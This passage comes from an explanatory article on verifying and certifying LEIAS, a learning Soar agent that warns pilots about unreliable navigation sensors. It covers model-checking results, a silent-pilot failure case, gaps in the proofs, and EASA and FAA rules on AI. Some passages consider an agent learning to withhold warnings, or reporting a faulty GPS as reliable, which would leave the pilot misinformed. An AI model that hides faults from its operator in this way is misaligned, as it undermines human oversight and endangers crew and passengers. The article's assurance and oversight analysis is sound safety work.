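AGREE used the contracts to prove nine rules about the team. One is that the sensor must not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. Another is that an unreliable sensor can stay in use only if the pilot disagreed with the agent, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

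These proofs assume that everyone keeps their contract. To check whether the agent's software does, the team wrote a translator from Soar, the architecture the agent runs on, to nuXmv, a model checker. A model checker is a program that works through the states a system can reach. The translator turns the conditions of each Soar rule into conditions for moving from one state to the next. The team ran 24 checks on the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 on an aborted landing. One check confirmed that the agent doesn't switch sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot has agreed.

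Verification and simulation together revealed nine errors. The agent had no rule for the pilot's agreement or disagreement, because another program was handling it. The agent also failed to check that the sensor it was switching to was reliable, although the contract required this check. A simulator session with only one bad sensor would probably not have revealed this second error.

A successful proof can also be wrong. An incorrectly declared variable once made nuXmv prove every property that should have failed. The software also didn't match the contracts exactly. The contracts refer to a "recommended" sensor, for instance, but the Soar agent had no such concept, so the team checked the nearest equivalent.

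The results also depend on which behaviors the engineers treat as possible. The team gave nuXmv a template of how the aircraft and its sensors behave. Without it, the program found failures in which the aircraft stayed at zero altitude on full throttle, and others in which faulty sensors recovered before the agent could diagnose them. The first kind is unrealistic, but the second could well happen to a GPS receiver when an aircraft flies past a jammer.

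### What happens when the pilot doesn't answer

For LEIAS, Ganeriwala and colleagues extended the contracts to cover the four error bands. They also used AMASE, a tool that adds faults to an AGREE model, to test what happens when the pilot breaks the agreement by not replying to a warning.

AMASE found a failure that takes only two steps:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | GPS | GPS |
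| Size of the GPS error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Agent's assessment of GPS | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Pilot's answer | None, and none due yet | None, although one is due |
| Was a reliable sensor available a step earlier? | Yes, by convention | Yes |
| Rule on unreliable sensors | Kept | Broken |

At the first step, GPS has only just become unreliable, so the rule allows the aircraft to keep using it. By the second step, none of the three permitted reasons applies. GPS was already unreliable, the agent had recommended another sensor, and the pilot had not disagreed. The aircraft nevertheless stays on GPS while the error grows from level 1 to level 2. (The model counts steps, not seconds, so it doesn't show how long this would last.)

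The cause is a conflict between two reasonable rules. The agent must not switch sensors without the pilot's agreement, but it must switch from a bad sensor to an available good one unless the pilot disagrees. The agent can obey both rules as long as the pilot answers, but if the pilot says nothing, it has to break one. Any design that waits for a reply has this problem, so its designers need to decide in advance whether silence counts as agreement.

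The automatic switch after five seconds of silence probably covers only the safety band, while the failure that AMASE found is in the two middle bands. Extending the switch to every warning would solve the problem, but it would give up the earlier guarantee that the sensor changes only with the pilot's agreement. The display would then have to tell the pilot that the agent had switched and offer a way to switch back.

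### Learning is missing from the proofs

The architecture model doesn't include LEIAS's learning rule. Ganeriwala and colleagues don't specify how much the pilot's answer changes the chance of a similar warning. The contracts cover the messages that make learning possible, such as the warning and the answer, but not what the agent concludes from them.

This seems to contradict *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. Davis, who led the project at Collins Aerospace, reports there that the team added a learning function to the earlier agent and proved that the resulting system met each requirement. Both statements can be true, because the requirements concern who answers whom and which sensor is in use. An agent can meet them whatever it has learned about Ben, so the proofs don't show that it has learned the right thing.

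They may not even rule out the silence that worries Carla. In the 2021 contracts, the agent's message to the pilot is its verdict on whether a sensor is reliable. The LEIAS contracts fix this verdict for the normal band and the safety band, but leave it open between them. If LEIAS still uses the verdict as the message, an agent that has learned to ignore an 80-metre error will report GPS as reliable. The rule about unreliable sensors then doesn't apply, and the proof succeeds even though the aircraft is following a position 80 metres off.

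The proofs don't establish that the display is accurate either, but engineers could add a separate contract requiring the colours on the severity bar to match what the agent will do. Once the designers had settled on one colour code, a model checker could test this for all 64 combinations of learned preferences. The check would fail if the agent still explored in flight. Finding out whether pilots read the colours correctly would require an experiment.

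The model also contains only one pilot, so it can't represent Carla taking over from Ben. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA conference paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes work at Iowa State University on this kind of omission. The team there concluded that engineers can't trust an automated safety analysis if the dangerous scenario was never in the model. A group at MIT has developed a method for finding such scenarios by searching for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority within a team. The unanswered warning is a gap in authority, and Ben's handover to Carla is a transfer.

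### Existing rules for cockpit equipment

A manufacturer that wanted to sell an aircraft with a learning agent would first have to satisfy the ordinary rules on cockpit equipment. As Neogi and colleagues explain, section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness regulations requires the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" and its design to let the crew intervene. The section applies to large airliners, but other types of aircraft have similar rules.

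A manufacturer could argue that a learning agent does not automatically fail this test, because the pilot can predict its behaviour as long as the display always shows the current rule. If the regulator accepted this argument, the display would become part of the case for approving the aircraft, and the manufacturer would need evidence that pilots who read it predict the next warning correctly. Nobody has published such evidence for LEIAS.

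Other rules require a design to alert the crew to failures that could lead to the loss of the aircraft. An agent could therefore learn to withhold a warning only if the manufacturer could show that the error could not lead to such a loss. The safety band in LEIAS has this purpose, though its limit might have to vary with the phase of flight.

Manufacturers also have to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, regulators asked committees at SAE International, which writes engineering standards, to address these assumptions more carefully. Neogi and colleagues report that a subcommittee has begun drafting guidance, but that the industry still has no established document on how to validate the assumptions. With Ben's agent, analysts would have to describe how a pilot would respond to the same GPS error with the warning and without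 it.

### Europe's rules on AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for AI, most of which are still proposals. In an overview for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) divides aviation AI into four levels. At level 0, software gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with the user. At level 1, it helps a person understand a situation or make a decision. At level 2, it can decide or act by itself under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention.

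LEIAS would probably be at level 1 when it warns the pilot about a sensor, and at level 2 when it switches sensors after five seconds. A learned preference could therefore affect both what the pilot knows and what the agent may do.

EASA has published three main documents on the subject since 2024:

| Document | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Machine learning at levels 1 and 2, including human-AI teaming |
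| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025 for three months of consultation | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 |

Concept papers aren't binding on their own, but EASA already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features the normal rules don't cover. A manufacturer could therefore have to meet parts of the guidance before it becomes a general rule.

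How EASA treats reinforcement learning matters most for LEIAS, which learns from reward and penalty. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says the November proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and two other kinds of machine learning, supervised (which uses labelled examples) and unsupervised (which looks for patterns in unlabelled data). LEIAS therefore appears to fall outside that proposal. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning only in Proposed Issue 03, which also covers symbolic AI, meaning systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and Soar agents combine reinforcement learning with symbolic AI.

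A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported the second proposal was due in 2026, but EASA's September overview lists only the first.

For displays, the overview calls for information that lets users understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. "GPS warnings off below 100 m" would state a limit, while "Learned from Ben" would state the assumption that the present pilot wants what Ben wanted. The overview also calls for a workable human role, including alerts, training and the ability to override the system, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Its suggested questions for manufacturers include whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A guarantee that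 the pilot answers every warning would be hard to defend under that question.

In *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the blogger mefby explains that Proposed Issue 03 separates two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability gives users the right information at the right moment, while development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators more technical detail. By this standard, the coloured bar in LEIAS is a reasonable attempt at operational explainability, but the panel of 12 scores belongs to development explainability and probably shouldn't be shown to pilots.

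In its overview, EASA also asks how organisations will detect worsening performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour once a system is in use. The overview doesn't specify whether an agent may keep learning in service.

### Learned or still learning?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes that distinction in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, separating learned AI, which stays fixed once in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a regulation. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. The drafts concentrate on models trained before they enter service, so they offer little guidance on an agent that learns from Ben between flights.

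Fixed systems are a sensible starting point. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that the traditional approach relies on software that behaves the same way every time and on a human who takes over if it fails. If an agent stops learning before flight, engineers will have tested the same version that flies. After an incident, investigators can also work out what the agent would have done, without first reconstructing what it had learned by then.

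It is less clear when learning should stop. Neogi and colleagues describe an experiment from the earlier project in which the team trained the agent with a scripted pilot for 50 trials. After about 35 trials, the score for warning settled around 1.70 and the score for not warning around −1.60. (Both lie outside the −1 to +1 range quoted for LEIAS, so the two versions probably calculated rewards differently.) The result depended on the starting values, and the researchers call the decision to end training "more an art than a science".

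At two errors an hour, 35 answers would take more than 17 hours of flying for each preference, even if Ben were as consistent as the script. If the agent stopped learning too early, it would keep a wrong lesson permanently. Freezing the agent also wouldn't help Carla if it had already learned from Ben. Neogi and colleagues warn that a learned component may no longer meet its specification when the user or the phase of flight changes. A frozen agent therefore still needs a display of what it has learned, though the pilot would have to read it only once.

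The same project produced the best evidence for letting an agent learn more. The team found that false alarms fell significantly when the agent could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and phases of flight, although Neogi and colleagues give no figures. Such an agent could have learned that Ben rejected GPS warnings only in descents.

But this makes the display harder to design. With three phases of flight, the six preferences in LEIAS would become 18, and the 64 possible combinations would become 262,144 (2^18). Each preference would also get a third as many answers on average, so the agent would learn more slowly.

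A computer could still check all 262,144. This is the strongest technical argument for bounded learning, in which the agent may change its behaviour only within limits that engineers have verified beforehand. The engineers would prove that every preference the agent could learn is acceptable, rather than that it will learn the right one. This method suits an agent that makes a few yes-or-no choices, but it wouldn't work for a neural network that can change millions of numbers by any amount. It also fits the general approach of Proposed Issue 03, which mefby describes as limiting uncertainty because nobody can check everything a learning system might do.

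Even the worst combination the agent could learn has to be acceptable. For LEIAS, that would be staying silent about every middle-band error from all three sensors. The agent shouldn't be able to learn this if it is unsafe in any phase of flight, but if it is always safe, a regulator could reasonably ask why the aircraft needs those warnings at all. Bounded learning therefore makes sense only for warnings that are useful but not essential, such as early notice of a GPS error that the pilot could safely discover later.

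### The research that regulators still need

*Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, a NASA report by Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), calls for research on how to show that learning components behave correctly and harmlessly, and on what makes communication between people and machines clear, timely and accurate. It also calls for research on how well human-machine teams perform as a whole, what happens when people and machines exchange roles, and how people in these teams cope with unforeseen dangers.

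There is reason to be careful about what an agent withholds, because pilots sometimes have to improvise. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of the incidents, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A pilot who has to improvise needs to know which instruments are wrong. An 80-metre GPS error might be harmless by itself but matter a great deal if lidar fails ten minutes later.

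In Penn State simulations of a drone delivery service with five vehicles and 60 flights, one flight would leave with too little charge unless somebody noticed a weak battery. No way of dividing the monitoring caught the problem without error, and monitoring tended to slip when the operators were busy. The Penn State team adds that missed monitoring usually goes unnoticed when everything else is going well, which is why airline procedures explicitly require crews to monitor. For a learning agent, the equivalent might be a checklist item requiring the pilot to read which warnings are off before every approach.

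Neogi and colleagues argue that nobody can write sound standards until this research is done. They suggest introducing new kinds of human-machine team gradually, beginning with work such as fighting wildfires or delivering hurricane relief, where the public benefit may justify more risk. A learning agent could start even more cautiously, by giving every warning as usual and recording which ones it would have withheld. Engineers could then see what it had learned before any pilot depended on it.

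If regulators later allowed such an agent to change its behavior based on what it had learned, even if only between flights, they would have to decide whether each change altered the approved design. If it did, an airline might need a new approval every time a pilot rejected enough warnings to cause a change. Bounded learning is therefore practical only if the original approval covers everything the agent could learn, including combinations of changes that no pilot would choose.
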